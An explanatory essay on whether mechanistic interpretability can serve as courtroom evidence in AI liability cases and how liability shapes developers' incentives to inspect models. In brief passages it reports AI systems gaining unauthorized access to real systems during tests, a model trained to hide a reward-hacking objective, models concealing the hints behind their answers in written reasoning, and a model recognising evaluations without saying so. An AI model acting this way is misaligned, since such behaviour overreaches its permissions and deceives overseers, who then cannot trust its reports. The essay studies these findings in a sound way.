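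Such an explanation might help answer a question raised by one case in the survey, *Anderson v. TikTok*. A mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a dangerous challenge from videos that TikTok had recommended. A federal appeals court allowed the suit to proceed in August 2024, and the case had not reached discovery when Cen and colleagues described it. They argue that the mother will have to show that the recommendation model's personalized targeting drew her daughter to the videos, which requires evidence of what the model was optimizing for.

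The natural place to start would be logs of what TikTok showed the girl and documents setting the model's goals. Experts could then change one detail of her profile, such as her age, and see whether the same model still recommended the videos. This test of behaviour might be enough. Looking inside the model would become more useful if several features of her profile had similar effects and the parties disagreed about which ones the model had used.

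### A proposed test for access to a model

Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for judges deciding such requests. At the first step, the request fails if the claimant can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with all the access the company has.

Second, the judge divides the benefit of the requested access by its risk to the company. This ratio must be at least as high as the ratio for the minimum access that would let the claimant reproduce the basis of the claim, such as permission to query the model. Third, the company can offer a safer alternative if it is equally useful for what the claimant wants to prove. The company can also refuse access and accept an adverse inference, which lets the judge or jury assume that the missing evidence would have hurt the company's case.

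The second step has a weakness when the request is for a model's weights. Cen and colleagues expect such requests to fail, but they measure the benefit by what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access another way. Suppose query access has a benefit of $1 million and exposes the developer to an expected loss of $100,000, so the ratio of benefit to loss is 10. For the weights, the benefit is $100 million, the cost of training a comparable model, and a leak would cost the developer $2 billion. If disclosure creates a 10% chance of a leak, the expected loss is $200 million and the ratio is only 0.5. If the expert works on the developer's own machines and the chance falls to 0.1%, the expected loss is $2 million and the ratio is 50, so the request passes easily even though the weights are no more useful as evidence.

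The first step better separates useful requests from useless ones. The insulin patient would not get the weights if the logs and the evaluation already proved the case. The child injured by a delivery drone would have a better argument, because the drone's single opaque model leaves no readable record of what it detected. But the child's lawyers would still have to persuade the judge that researchers with full access to the model could find out why the drone crashed.

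## What a mechanistic explanation can prove, and whether a court would accept it

A mechanistic explanation would help a court mainly with causation. But the methods are new, and two competent experts could give different explanations of the same insulin overdose.

### How researchers make a mechanistic explanation

A language model passes text through many layers of neurons, small units that each calculate a number. Researchers long found neurons hard to interpret because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) avoids this problem by using attribution graphs, diagrams of the steps between a prompt and the model's output, to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

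The researchers first trained a replacement model, which imitates the original's neurons with 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The researchers named features by reading text that activated them. The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt they added corrections, which nobody can interpret, to make the replacement match the original.

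Next, they calculate how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the output. They discard the weak connections and group features with similar meanings by hand. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

That graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers still had to test it on the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

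An expert who had the logged input and the exact version of the model could do the same for the insulin pump. Suppose the right dose was 2 units and the model wrote 20. The graph might lead from a glucose reading to the unit-confusing feature, and from there to "20". The expert would then suppress the feature and check whether the model writes "2".

Such a graph may not be available. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. If the prompt in the overdose case is like the other three quarters, the patient has no explanation to offer the court.

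### Suppressing a feature and the "but for" test

A claimant normally has to show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness or the product's defect. Researchers can test something unusually close to this by rerunning a model with one feature suppressed, whereas nobody can repeat a car crash with better brakes and everything else unchanged.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a good example in *Circuits Updates*, though they describe the work as preliminary. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence saying that the user planned to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the errors to a feature associated with refusal, which kept the model from attending to the correct option. Reducing the activation of that one feature raised accuracy to 93%.

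The model gave about 62 right answers under the harmful framing and about 120 after the intervention. If the intervention did not change any right answers to wrong ones, it corrected 58 of the 67 errors. For the other nine, the experiment does not show that the feature was necessary for the error. An expert who knew only the overall result therefore could not say with certainty that the feature caused a particular wrong answer, and would have to run the experiment on that question.

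An opposing lawyer could also object to how researchers suppress features. Lindsey and colleagues set features to a negative multiple of their original value, which goes further than switching them off. The "but for" test concerns what would have happened without the cause, but this experiment shows what happens when the feature is reversed. Reversing a feature might correct an error that the feature did not cause. The patient's expert should therefore also report what the model does with the feature set to zero, or to its usual level when the model calculates doses correctly.

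The test can also miss a real cause. In the Dallas example, the model used a shortcut to "Austin" as well as the route through Texas. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If two internal routes would each have led to the tenfold dose, suppressing either one alone changes nothing, so neither looks like the cause.

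Courts have faced this problem in fire cases. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), Minnesota's Supreme Court held that a railway could be liable for a fire that merged with another, even if the other fire might have destroyed the property anyway. The insulin patient has an easier case because both routes are inside the same developer's model. The expert can suppress them together, and it hardly matters for a claim under the Directive which one was responsible.

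### What the experiment leaves unproved

Suppressing the Texas features turns a correct answer into a wrong one, and suppressing a faulty feature might do the reverse. This kind of experiment shows which features affected the output, but the patient needs other evidence that the output was unsafe or that someone was careless.

Explaining why a model behaved as it did may not establish who was at fault. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, after another company misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Interpretability research might help explain the models' behavior, but a company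 whose systems they entered would probably learn more about fault from records of who set up the test environment and whether anyone checked its internet connection.

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) tries to connect mechanism to fault more directly. It argues that the design of language models makes invented court citations a foreseeable risk. The paper simplifies a model to a single attention head, the component that sets how much weight each earlier word receives. It represents each type of text, such as correct legal analysis or fabrication, as a point with coordinates that the researchers chose. In their calculation, this simplified model produces six correct steps and then starts to fabricate.

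The switch depends on the chosen coordinates. If the first coordinate for fabrication were 0.7 instead of 0.9, and everything else stayed the same, the model would never switch. Restrepo and colleagues call their model an intentional simplification, but a simplification this sensitive to its assumptions is poor evidence about a commercial product. The conclusion may still be right, though it is much easier to prove that invented citations are foreseeable by pointing to the many lawyers who have already filed them.

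### Searching for a flaw that nobody has described

The patient's expert has a harder task without an internal note identifying the feature to look for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. They trained the model to exploit errors in the automated scoring systems that developers use in training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes that did not call for it, because its training data said that the scoring systems scored this highly. The model did not reveal the objective when asked.

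Four teams investigated a model without knowing its objective. The three with access to the model's weights and training data found it, and the one that could only query the model did not. This is some of the best evidence that a claimant's expert may need more than query access. But there were only four teams, and the training data may have helped the successful teams more than the weights did.

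A newer result makes that second doubt less important. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool that describes a model's internal activity in plain language. One copy of the model writes the description, and another tries to reconstruct the original activity from it. AI agents that used the tool to investigate deliberately misaligned models did better than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing the training data.

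A jury would understand such a description immediately, which is also a reason for caution, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods, and a court should expect the same. If the tool reports that the model interpreted a reading in the wrong unit, the expert can test that by intervention.

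Research of this kind could also show that a developer's fix did not work. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge and found that most of them seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. If a developer's defense is that it removed dangerous instructions from a model, a claimant could ask for a test of whether the model still contains them.

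### Why the model's own reasoning is not enough

Reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers would take much less work than producing a mechanistic explanation. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how reliable this reasoning is. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

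A sentence in the pump maker's instructions may therefore have caused the overdose even if the model's logged reasoning doesn't mention it, so the omission would prove little in court. A better test would be to remove the sentence and replay the input, which would not require access to the model's internals.

Newer models may leave less of their reasoning in the log. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team now does more forensic work on why models misbehaved. If the trend continues, logs will still show what a model did, but mechanistic explanations will become more valuable as evidence of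 why it did it.

### How two experts could explain the same overdose differently

Even a good experiment may not single out one explanation. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations of their behaviour. They found that different circuits (connected groups of internal parts) within the same network could each reproduce the behaviour, and that a single circuit could fit several interpretations. Commercial models are too large for researchers to check every alternative this way, and there is little reason to expect that they have fewer possible explanations.

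An expert who makes an attribution graph must also make many choices, such as how to train the replacement model, which connections to discard and which features to group together. Even naming one neuron involves a choice. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds "John" when a model names either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically written description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. One expert could name the neuron after what activates it and another after what it contributes, and a jury might think they were talking about different things.

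Some disagreements between experts will be about who is responsible rather than how the model works. In the insulin case, the patient's expert suppresses the unit-confusing feature, sees the model write the right dose, and blames the model. The developer's expert suppresses a feature that responds to readings without a unit, gets the same result, and blames the pump maker's software for leaving out the unit. But both features may be steps in the same chain, in which case both experiments are correct. The court then has to decide whether a dosing model should cope with a missing unit, because further experiments on the features can't settle that question.

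### How the late 2026 findings on neurons change the picture

Attribution graphs depend on a replacement model because researchers thought individual neurons were too tangled to study. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they were mostly wrong. In 2023 an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

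Two teams published supporting results in November. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another open model. This increased the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. An expert may therefore be able to ignore most of the neuron activity behind an output.

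These findings could remove one of the better objections to an attribution graph, which is that it explains an imitation of the developer's product. That objection no longer applies if an expert can work with the model's own neurons. Both parties would also start from the same neurons, whereas otherwise each might train its own replacement model, so their results should be easier to compare.

Even if each neuron were easy to interpret, experts could still disagree about why the model gave a particular dose, because the explanation could involve hundreds of neurons and two experts could group them differently. A court also could not tell from the neurons how often the model gets a dose wrong.

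### What would limit the disagreement

Experts on both sides need to test the same model under the same conditions, so the developer has to preserve the exact version of the model, the logged input, the standing instructions and the settings that control randomness. If the developer keeps only a later version, each side can blame differences in the results on the update.

The experts should also agree on the test before they run it, for example on how far they will suppress a feature, how many times they will replay the input and what else must stay the same. Each expert would then predict the result in writing. If one predicts that suppressing a feature will cut the tenfold doses from 300 in 1,000 replays to fewer than 10, and the other predicts no change, the experiment will show that at least one of them is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues took a similar precaution by naming and grouping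 their features before they measured the effect of suppressing them.

The most useful figure would be an error rate measured on cases where the right answer is known. As in the auditing game, researchers could plant known flaws in copies of a model and ask experts to find them. Suppose an expert identifies a planted unit error in 18 of 20 faulty copies, and wrongly reports one in 2 of 20 sound copies. A positive finding is nine times as likely from a faulty model as from a sound one. If the court had thought a unit error 50% likely, it should think it 90% likely after a positive finding.

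But twenty copies of each kind are too few for much confidence. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 32%, in which case the probability would rise only to about 74%. A flaw that researchers planted may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

### Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors

In American federal courts, the judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions: it will help the judge or jury, it rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable methods, and the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. For the insulin patient, the logs and the preserved model would be the main facts and data.

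In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed five factors that help judges decide whether a scientific method is reliable, but made none of them a strict requirement. New York and some other states still rely mainly on whether experts generally accept the method.

**Testing.** An attribution graph does well on this factor because an expert can suppress a feature in the model and check whether the effect matches the graph's prediction. But some of these tests are weaker than they look because, as Lindsey and colleagues explain, their method guarantees that the experiment will agree with the graph for certain effects inside the model. They treat changes in the model's output as the most important confirmation, and a judge should do the same.

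**Peer review and publication.** Anthropic published the attribution graphs on its own research site rather than in a journal, though other researchers can still look for mistakes. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. These seem more reassuring than the approval of two or three anonymous reviewers. But no outsider has reviewed the graph in this overdose case, so the other side's expert would have to do it.

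The **error rate** is probably the weakest point. Graphs gave satisfying insight for a quarter of prompts, but that figure measures how often the method produces something useful, not how often its explanations are wrong. Tigges and colleagues report error rates for descriptions of single neurons. Given such a description, another model could predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, compared with random text.

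If the 5% error rate applies equally to passages that do and don't activate the neuron, and the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, only about 2% of predicted firings would be real. Even a correct description of a neuron would be only one part of explaining an overdose.

**Standards.** Interpretability has no written protocols like those of a DNA laboratory, and its tools change quickly. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had described an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that more reliably found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. An expert who used the first version in a report that summer could have to explain at trial why the improved one gave a different result.

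**General acceptance.** Researchers at several organizations use attribution graphs, so the method is not fringe. But Cammarata argues that the field should study neurons directly instead of training a second model to untangle them, and a developer could cite this as evidence that experts disagree about the method's foundations. Experts can also accept the method as a way to generate hypotheses without accepting it as a way to establish what caused an accident.

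Whether a judge admits the testimony will probably depend on how much the expert tries to prove. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between it and the data is too great. An expert would stay close to the data by testifying that suppressing a feature reduced the number of tenfold doses from 300 in 1,000 replays to 4. Testifying that the model "did not understand" insulin, or that its developer should have known about the feature, would be a much larger step.

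A judge can admit the first statement and exclude the others. The patient loses little, because the experiment is the useful part.

### The stalled Rule 707

Proposed Rule 707 would apply when a party presents an AI system's output without an expert and the same evidence would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The party would have to meet the four conditions of Rule 702. For example, the rule would cover a facial recognition match presented by an employee who ran the system but doesn't know how it works.

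The logs of the insulin overdose would normally fall outside this rule, because the patient offers them to prove what the model wrote, not as a sound medical opinion about the dose. But the rule could apply to some interpretability tools, because they are AI systems themselves. If the patient's lawyer showed the jury a tool's plain-language description of the model's internal activity without calling an expert, the judge would have to consider whether the tool is reliable.

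*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised draft under which the party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. If nobody can explain the system, the draft note says that in most cases the court should find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. But the party can overcome this problem if an expert shows how the system was trained and validation studies show that it rarely errs.

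The note addresses evidence produced by AI, but its reasoning applies equally to AI that causes injuries. If a low measured error rate can make up for the lack of an explanation when a party wants to rely on an AI system, a high error rate should be able to show that a system is unsafe, even without an explanation. The note also advises courts to consider whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system. This factor would weigh against a developer that presents its own interpretability findings but refuses access to the model.

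Proposed Rule 707 will not apply soon, if ever. The advisory committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it, and the committee above it agreed in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts the earliest start more than three years away. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* refers to a symposium scheduled for October on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, an expert who relies on an AI tool has to satisfy Rule 702.

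### Court-appointed experts in Germany

German civil courts have no jury to protect from unreliable science and no equivalent of a *Daubert* hearing. Under § 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure, judges assess the evidence freely and must give reasons for their conclusions. A German judge would therefore be less likely than an American judge to exclude a mechanistic explanation, but could still find it unconvincing.

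The court normally chooses the expert, but it must accept a person the parties agree on. It can also direct the expert's work. In the insulin case, it might ask the expert whether the logged input leads this version of the model to give a tenfold dose, and whether suppressing a particular feature prevents that. The parties can question the expert about the written report, and the court can order a new report if the first is inadequate.

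Each party may also submit a report from its own expert. German courts treat this report as part of the party's argument rather than as expert evidence, but a judge must not ignore a serious contradiction between it and the findings of the court's expert. Two rival explanations could therefore reach a German court as well, but there a neutral person would have to compare them.

Finding that expert could be difficult, because many qualified people have ties to AI developers and a party can reject an expert if there is reason to doubt their impartiality. The patient would usually have to advance the expert's costs on any point the patient must prove, and would recover them only after winning. The cost could rule out an open-ended investigation of a large model before anyone discusses its scientific merits.

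### Epidemiology without a known mechanism

Courts have long accepted that a product causes harm even when they don't know how. Epidemiologists compare how often users and non-users of a product fall ill. If the product more than doubles the risk, some American courts infer that it probably caused a particular user's illness. When the risk with the product is *R* times the risk without it, the product accounts for (*R* − 1)/*R* of the cases among users, which exceeds 50% when *R* is greater than 2.

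The same method works for an AI model. Suppose pumps running one version of the model give a tenfold overdose 30 times per million doses, and otherwise identical pumps running another version do so 10 times. The risk is three times as high, so about two thirds of the overdoses with the first version are due to the difference between the versions. That could satisfy an American court without any account of the model's internals. The first version would have to be ten times as dangerous as the second to reach the roughly 90% that German doctrine requires.

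*Daubert* itself shows the risk of relying on mechanism alone. Two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused birth defects. Their experts cited animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of existing data. More than 30 published studies of human patients had found no link. After the Supreme Court sent the case back, the appeals court excluded the families' experts and required evidence that the drug more than doubled the risk.

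Researchers can experiment on an exact copy of the model that caused an injury, so a mechanistic explanation bears much more directly on that injury than an animal study does on a human birth defect. Still, a patient whose expert describes an alarming feature in the model should expect questions about how often that feature leads to a wrong dose.

German courts have also accepted proof of causation without a known mechanism, even in criminal law. In 1990 the Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the convictions of managers whose company had kept selling a leather spray after users developed breathing problems. Chemists never identified the substance responsible. The court held that identifying it was unnecessary because the trial court had properly established that the spray was the cause by ruling out the alternatives. The European ruling on the hepatitis B vaccine relies on similar reasoning.

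### Should audits rest on interpretability?

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, want developers to design models for inspection from the start, instead of trying to explain them afterwards. These models would have separable parts and keep unalterable records linking each decision to the internal circuit behind it. Auditors could repeat standard interventions on every new version to check that important circuits still work. Certification bodies, insurers and large customers could rely on the results.

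Sengupta and colleagues mainly argue that good behaviour in tests does not prove that a model works as it should inside. A model may behave well for the wrong reasons and fail when conditions change. Tests in which people try to provoke bad behaviour show that failures happen, but not why. They therefore think that only evidence about internal causes can give auditors real assurance.

The proposal would help greatly in a lawsuit because the record would already exist, so the expert would not have to reconstruct the model's state months after the accident. If the pump's model had kept such records, the patient could learn within hours whether the unit-confusing feature was active that night.

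Sengupta and colleagues raise many of the objections to the proposal themselves. They acknowledge that interpretability takes a great deal of computing power and expert labour, that researchers lack widely adopted standards for judging explanations, and that several explanations may fit the same behaviour. They also warn of "explanation theater", in which a compelling explanation of a model does not survive scrutiny. An audit that certified such an explanation could be worse than no audit, because the developer could later present the certificate in court as proof that it had taken care.

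Their claim that behavioural tests cannot provide good evidence also goes too far, at least for liability. The evaluation of the insulin model bears directly on safety, and anyone with access can repeat it. The findings on neurons make the technical side of the proposal more plausible than it was in 2025. But an auditor choosing between tracing the unit-confusing feature and running another 100,000 test dialogues should, for now, usually run the dialogues. Interpretability is worth the extra effort when ordinary tests are unlikely to trigger the flaw, or when the auditor suspects that the model behaves differently because it detects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases of this in Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes represented internally that it was being evaluated without any mention of this in its output.

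## When liability makes it pay to look inside a model, and when it pays not to

Most inspections of a model's internals happen only if the developer pays for them. A developer that expects lawsuits has a reason to find flaws before they hurt anyone, but also a reason not to look, because its findings can help a claimant win. Which reason is stronger depends mainly on how often injured people recover their losses and on how courts treat a developer that never looked.

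### A €50,000 inspection

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model contains a serious flaw. If the flaw exists, it has a 10% chance of causing €10 million of harm. Searching the model's internals would cost €50,000 and, if the flaw exists, would find it 80% of the time. Repairing it would cost €300,000.

If the developer doesn't look, the expected harm is 20% × 10% × €10 million, or €200,000. The developer pays only if the victims win compensation. If the probability of that is *r*, the developer's expected cost is 200*r* thousand euros.

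If the developer looks, it pays €50,000 for the search. It has a 16% chance of finding a flaw, which adds an expected €48,000 in repairs. There is also a 4% chance that the researchers miss an existing flaw, which leaves €40,000 of expected harm. Looking therefore has an expected cost of 98 + 40*r* thousand euros, which is cheaper than not looking only if *r* is above about 61%.

| Chance that victims recover | Cost of not looking | Cost of looking | Cheaper for the developer |
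|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (fault is hard to prove) | €60,000 | €110,000 | Not looking |
| 70% (presumptions apply) | €140,000 | €126,000 | Looking |
| 100% | €200,000 | €138,000 | Looking |

The last row also gives the cost to society, since somebody bears the harm whether or not the developer pays for it. The inspection saves society €62,000. But if victims recover damages only 30% of the time, the developer loses €50,000 by inspecting.

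The threshold falls quickly as more people use the model. If the same flaw would cause €100 million of harm and nothing else changes, looking pays once *r* exceeds about 6%. Developers of widely used models therefore have much less to gain from not looking than in this example, provided they can pay the damages.

Liability can also lead a developer to test its model without looking inside it. Suppose an ordinary evaluation costs €5,000 and finds the flaw 70% of the time. The developer's total cost is then €47,000 + €60,000*r*, which is less than the total cost with the internal search, whatever the value of *r*. Even if the internal search found 80% of the flaws that the evaluation missed, adding it afterwards would cost about €64,000 on average, including repairs, and prevent at most €48,000 of harm. Looking inside would pay only if it became cheaper, if the possible harm were larger, or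 if the evaluation were unlikely to trigger the flaw.

### When the developer pays for all the harm

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) provides the basic economic analysis of this choice. As Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarize it in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), people who might injure others do not know how serious the harm would be but can find out. Under strict liability, they acquire the amount of information that is best for society and then take the right amount of care. This is because, as the last row of the table shows, a developer that pays for all the harm saves exactly as much by looking inside the model as society does.

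This result depends on strong assumptions. The developer must care only about its average costs and have no insurance. Victims must also recover everything they lose, which requires that courts make no mistakes and that the developer has enough money to pay. In the example, strict liability gives the developer the right incentive at *r* = 100% and the wrong one at 30%.

Shavell concluded that the outcome under negligence depends on the details of the rule. A court might look only at the developer's precautions, or it might also ask whether the developer should have informed itself. In the example, a developer that never looked is not liable if the court asks only whether it repaired the flaws it knew about. It is likely to be liable if the court also asks whether it should have looked, because €98,000 of searching and repairs would have prevented €160,000 of expected harm.

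Even then, the claimant has to prove that a search would have found the flaw. An 80% detection rate is enough for an American court but not for a German one, which must be fully convinced. At 40%, the claimant would probably lose on this point in an American court too. A developer that doesn't use interpretability tools can therefore avoid liability because the tools are weak.

A negligence rule can also make developers look too much. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report an argument by Louis Kaplow and Shavell that people who take due care escape liability, so they gain more from information than society does. Suppose a developer that looks inside its model owes nothing for harm from flaws it misses, while one that doesn't look always pays for the harm. If the search cost €130,000, the developer would look, because looking would cost it €178,000 on average and not looking would cost it €200,000.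 But the search, the repairs and the remaining harm would cost society €218,000 on average, which is more than the €200,000 cost of not looking.

### Insurance and damages that the developer cannot pay

Bajtelsmit and Thistle add insurance to the model and assume that potential injurers dislike risk. In their version, information is free, insurers charge a fair price, and the premium can depend on how careful the customer is. Information can still have negative value for a potential injurer under both strict liability and negligence.

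Suppose that looking is free and always finds the flaw, victims always recover, and a repair costs €950,000. A developer that hasn't looked can insure itself fully for €200,000. If it looks first, it has an 80% chance of paying nothing and a 20% chance of paying for the repair. The average cost is €190,000, slightly less than the insurance, but a small company may prefer to pay €200,000 for certain rather than take a 20% chance of a bill that could ruin it.

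A large developer can absorb such a bill, so this argument applies mainly to small ones. Insurers can also restore part of the incentive by raising a customer's premium after a claim. They could charge more to developers that refuse an inspection, too.

Strict liability also works badly when the possible damages exceed everything a developer owns, because the developer then has too little reason to pay for safety. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. Basic safety measures cost $10 million and leave a 1% risk of this catastrophe. Advanced measures cost $50 million and halve the risk. The extra $40 million would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. But the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so the extra spending would reduce its expected liability by just $25 million.

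Under negligence, the advanced measures could pay for themselves. If a court would accept them as reasonable care, the developer no longer faces the remaining 1% risk of losing $5 billion, which saves it an expected $50 million. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt comprehensive measures, which cost $200 million and reduce the risk to 0.1%. On these figures that incentive is too weak, because the additional spending exceeds what the developer could save in court. A regulator would probably have to require inspections aimed at the largest risks.

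### Choosing ignorance

So far we have assumed that victims are equally likely to recover damages whether or not the developer looked inside the model. In practice, claimants often need evidence that only the developer can produce. The best-known statement of this problem is *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), by the law professor Wendy Wagner. Ramakrishnan cites it for the perverse incentives that causation rules create in toxic-substance cases.

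A person who blames a chemical for a disease normally has to prove that the chemical can cause it. If nobody has studied the question, the claimant is likely to lose. Often only the manufacturer has both the money and the opportunity to study it early. A manufacturer that doesn't test saves the cost of the research and avoids creating evidence against itself. Margaret Berger, another American law professor, explained in the same year why it can be rational for a company neither to test its product nor to reveal what it knows.

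This reasoning works only if outsiders cannot easily do the research, no authority requires it, and courts do not hold its absence against the manufacturer. The first condition fits AI models less well than chemicals, because anyone who can query a model often enough can measure how frequently it confuses units, in days rather than the years a cancer study may take. Ignorance protects an AI developer better when the flaw has a rare trigger that outsiders are unlikely to find by querying, or when it is unclear which system caused the injury.

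Ramakrishnan gives an example of the second situation. When criminals use a model for a cyberattack through the developer's servers, its logs may record the attack. If the developer has published the weights, the criminals can run the model on their own computers, and the victims may never be able to prove which model the criminals used. Publishing the weights can therefore lower the developer's legal risk, even though it is the more dangerous way to release the model.

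### What an inspection record does to the developer's chances

A record of the inspection can help either side, depending on what the researchers found and what the developer did next.

Interpretability evidence is most damaging to a developer when it found the flaw and released the model anyway. Suppose victims normally recover 70% of the time, but 95% of the time when the developer's files show that it knew about the flaw. Suppose also that half of the flaws turn up too late to repair before a fixed release date. Looking then costs the developer €178,000 on average, compared with €140,000 for not looking. A developer that doubts it will act on what it finds therefore has a financial reason not to look.

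In the United States, the difference can be larger because a developer that knew of a flaw may have to pay punitive damages. In *Benavides*, punitive damages were almost five times the compensation. This risk gives a developer a very strong reason to repair a flaw it has found, but also a stronger reason not to look for flaws if it expects repairs to be difficult.

If the developer's researchers searched carefully and missed the flaw, the record helps the developer in a negligence case because it is evidence of reasonable care. But the benefit is limited, because a search that works 80% of the time leaves few flaws to sue over. Even if careful developers never had to pay for the flaws they missed, looking would still cost €98,000. Looking would therefore save money only if victims of developers that didn't look recovered more than 49% of the time. Without this protection the threshold is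 61%, so the protection doesn't change the decision where fault is hard to prove and *r* is 30%.

A rule that counts missing evidence against the developer has a much larger effect. Suppose victims recover 70% of the time from a developer that has no inspection record, and 30% of the time from one that looked and missed the flaw. Not looking now costs the developer €140,000, and looking costs €110,000. In this example, the expected harm is €200,000 if the developer doesn't look and €40,000 if it does, so changing victims' chances of recovery has five times the effect when it applies to developers that didn't look as when the same change applies to those that did.

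Such a rule has to cover tests that the developer never ran. If it covers only documents that the developer withholds, it makes creating a document riskier and leaves ignorance as safe as before. In *Mobley*, Workday successfully resisted a request for evaluation data by saying that none existed for its matching tool. A company that wanted to protect itself by not testing could expect the same answer to work, though the case doesn't show that Workday had this motive.

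Ramakrishnan discusses several laws that would make it more expensive for developers not to look for risks. A developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the harm, or had not employed independent investigators to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not employing them. In the example with *r* = 30%, doubling the damages for developers that didn't look would raise the cost of not looking to €120,000, just above the €110,000 cost of looking. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change could fully counteract the incentive to avoid evidence.

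### Negligence and the Directive compared

Under negligence, a developer can be liable for ignoring a flaw it knew about or for failing to look for one. Its incentive to look inside a model depends on which is easier for a claimant to prove. A note in the developer's files is enough to prove that it knew about a flaw, whereas proving that a search was affordable and would have worked requires an expert.

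Under the Directive, a developer cannot defend itself by saying it did not know about a defect, and the development-risk defence helps only if nobody could have discovered the defect. This removes one reason not to look inside a model, but developers still have another, because the claimant must prove a defect and a causal link, and the developer's documents may supply the proof.

Ramakrishnan thinks this remaining problem is worse under strict liability than under negligence. Evidence that the product causes harm is more expensive for a company that has to pay regardless of how careful it was. Under negligence, a developer that avoids evidence at least risks a jury finding the avoidance careless. Evidence of bad conduct would still matter under strict liability in the United States, where it can increase damages for pain and suffering and lead to punitive damages. European developers have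 less to fear from punitive damages because the Directive provides for compensation rather than punishment.

This differs from Shavell's result that strict liability gives the right incentive to learn. Shavell assumes the developer pays for the harm it causes whatever evidence it has created, while Ramakrishnan assumes it pays only if the victims can prove causation. Suppose that under strict liability victims recover 40% of the time without inspection records and 80% of the time with them, because even notes that missed the flaw help an expert to trace it. If not looking costs the developer €80,000 and looking costs €130,000, it prefers not to look.

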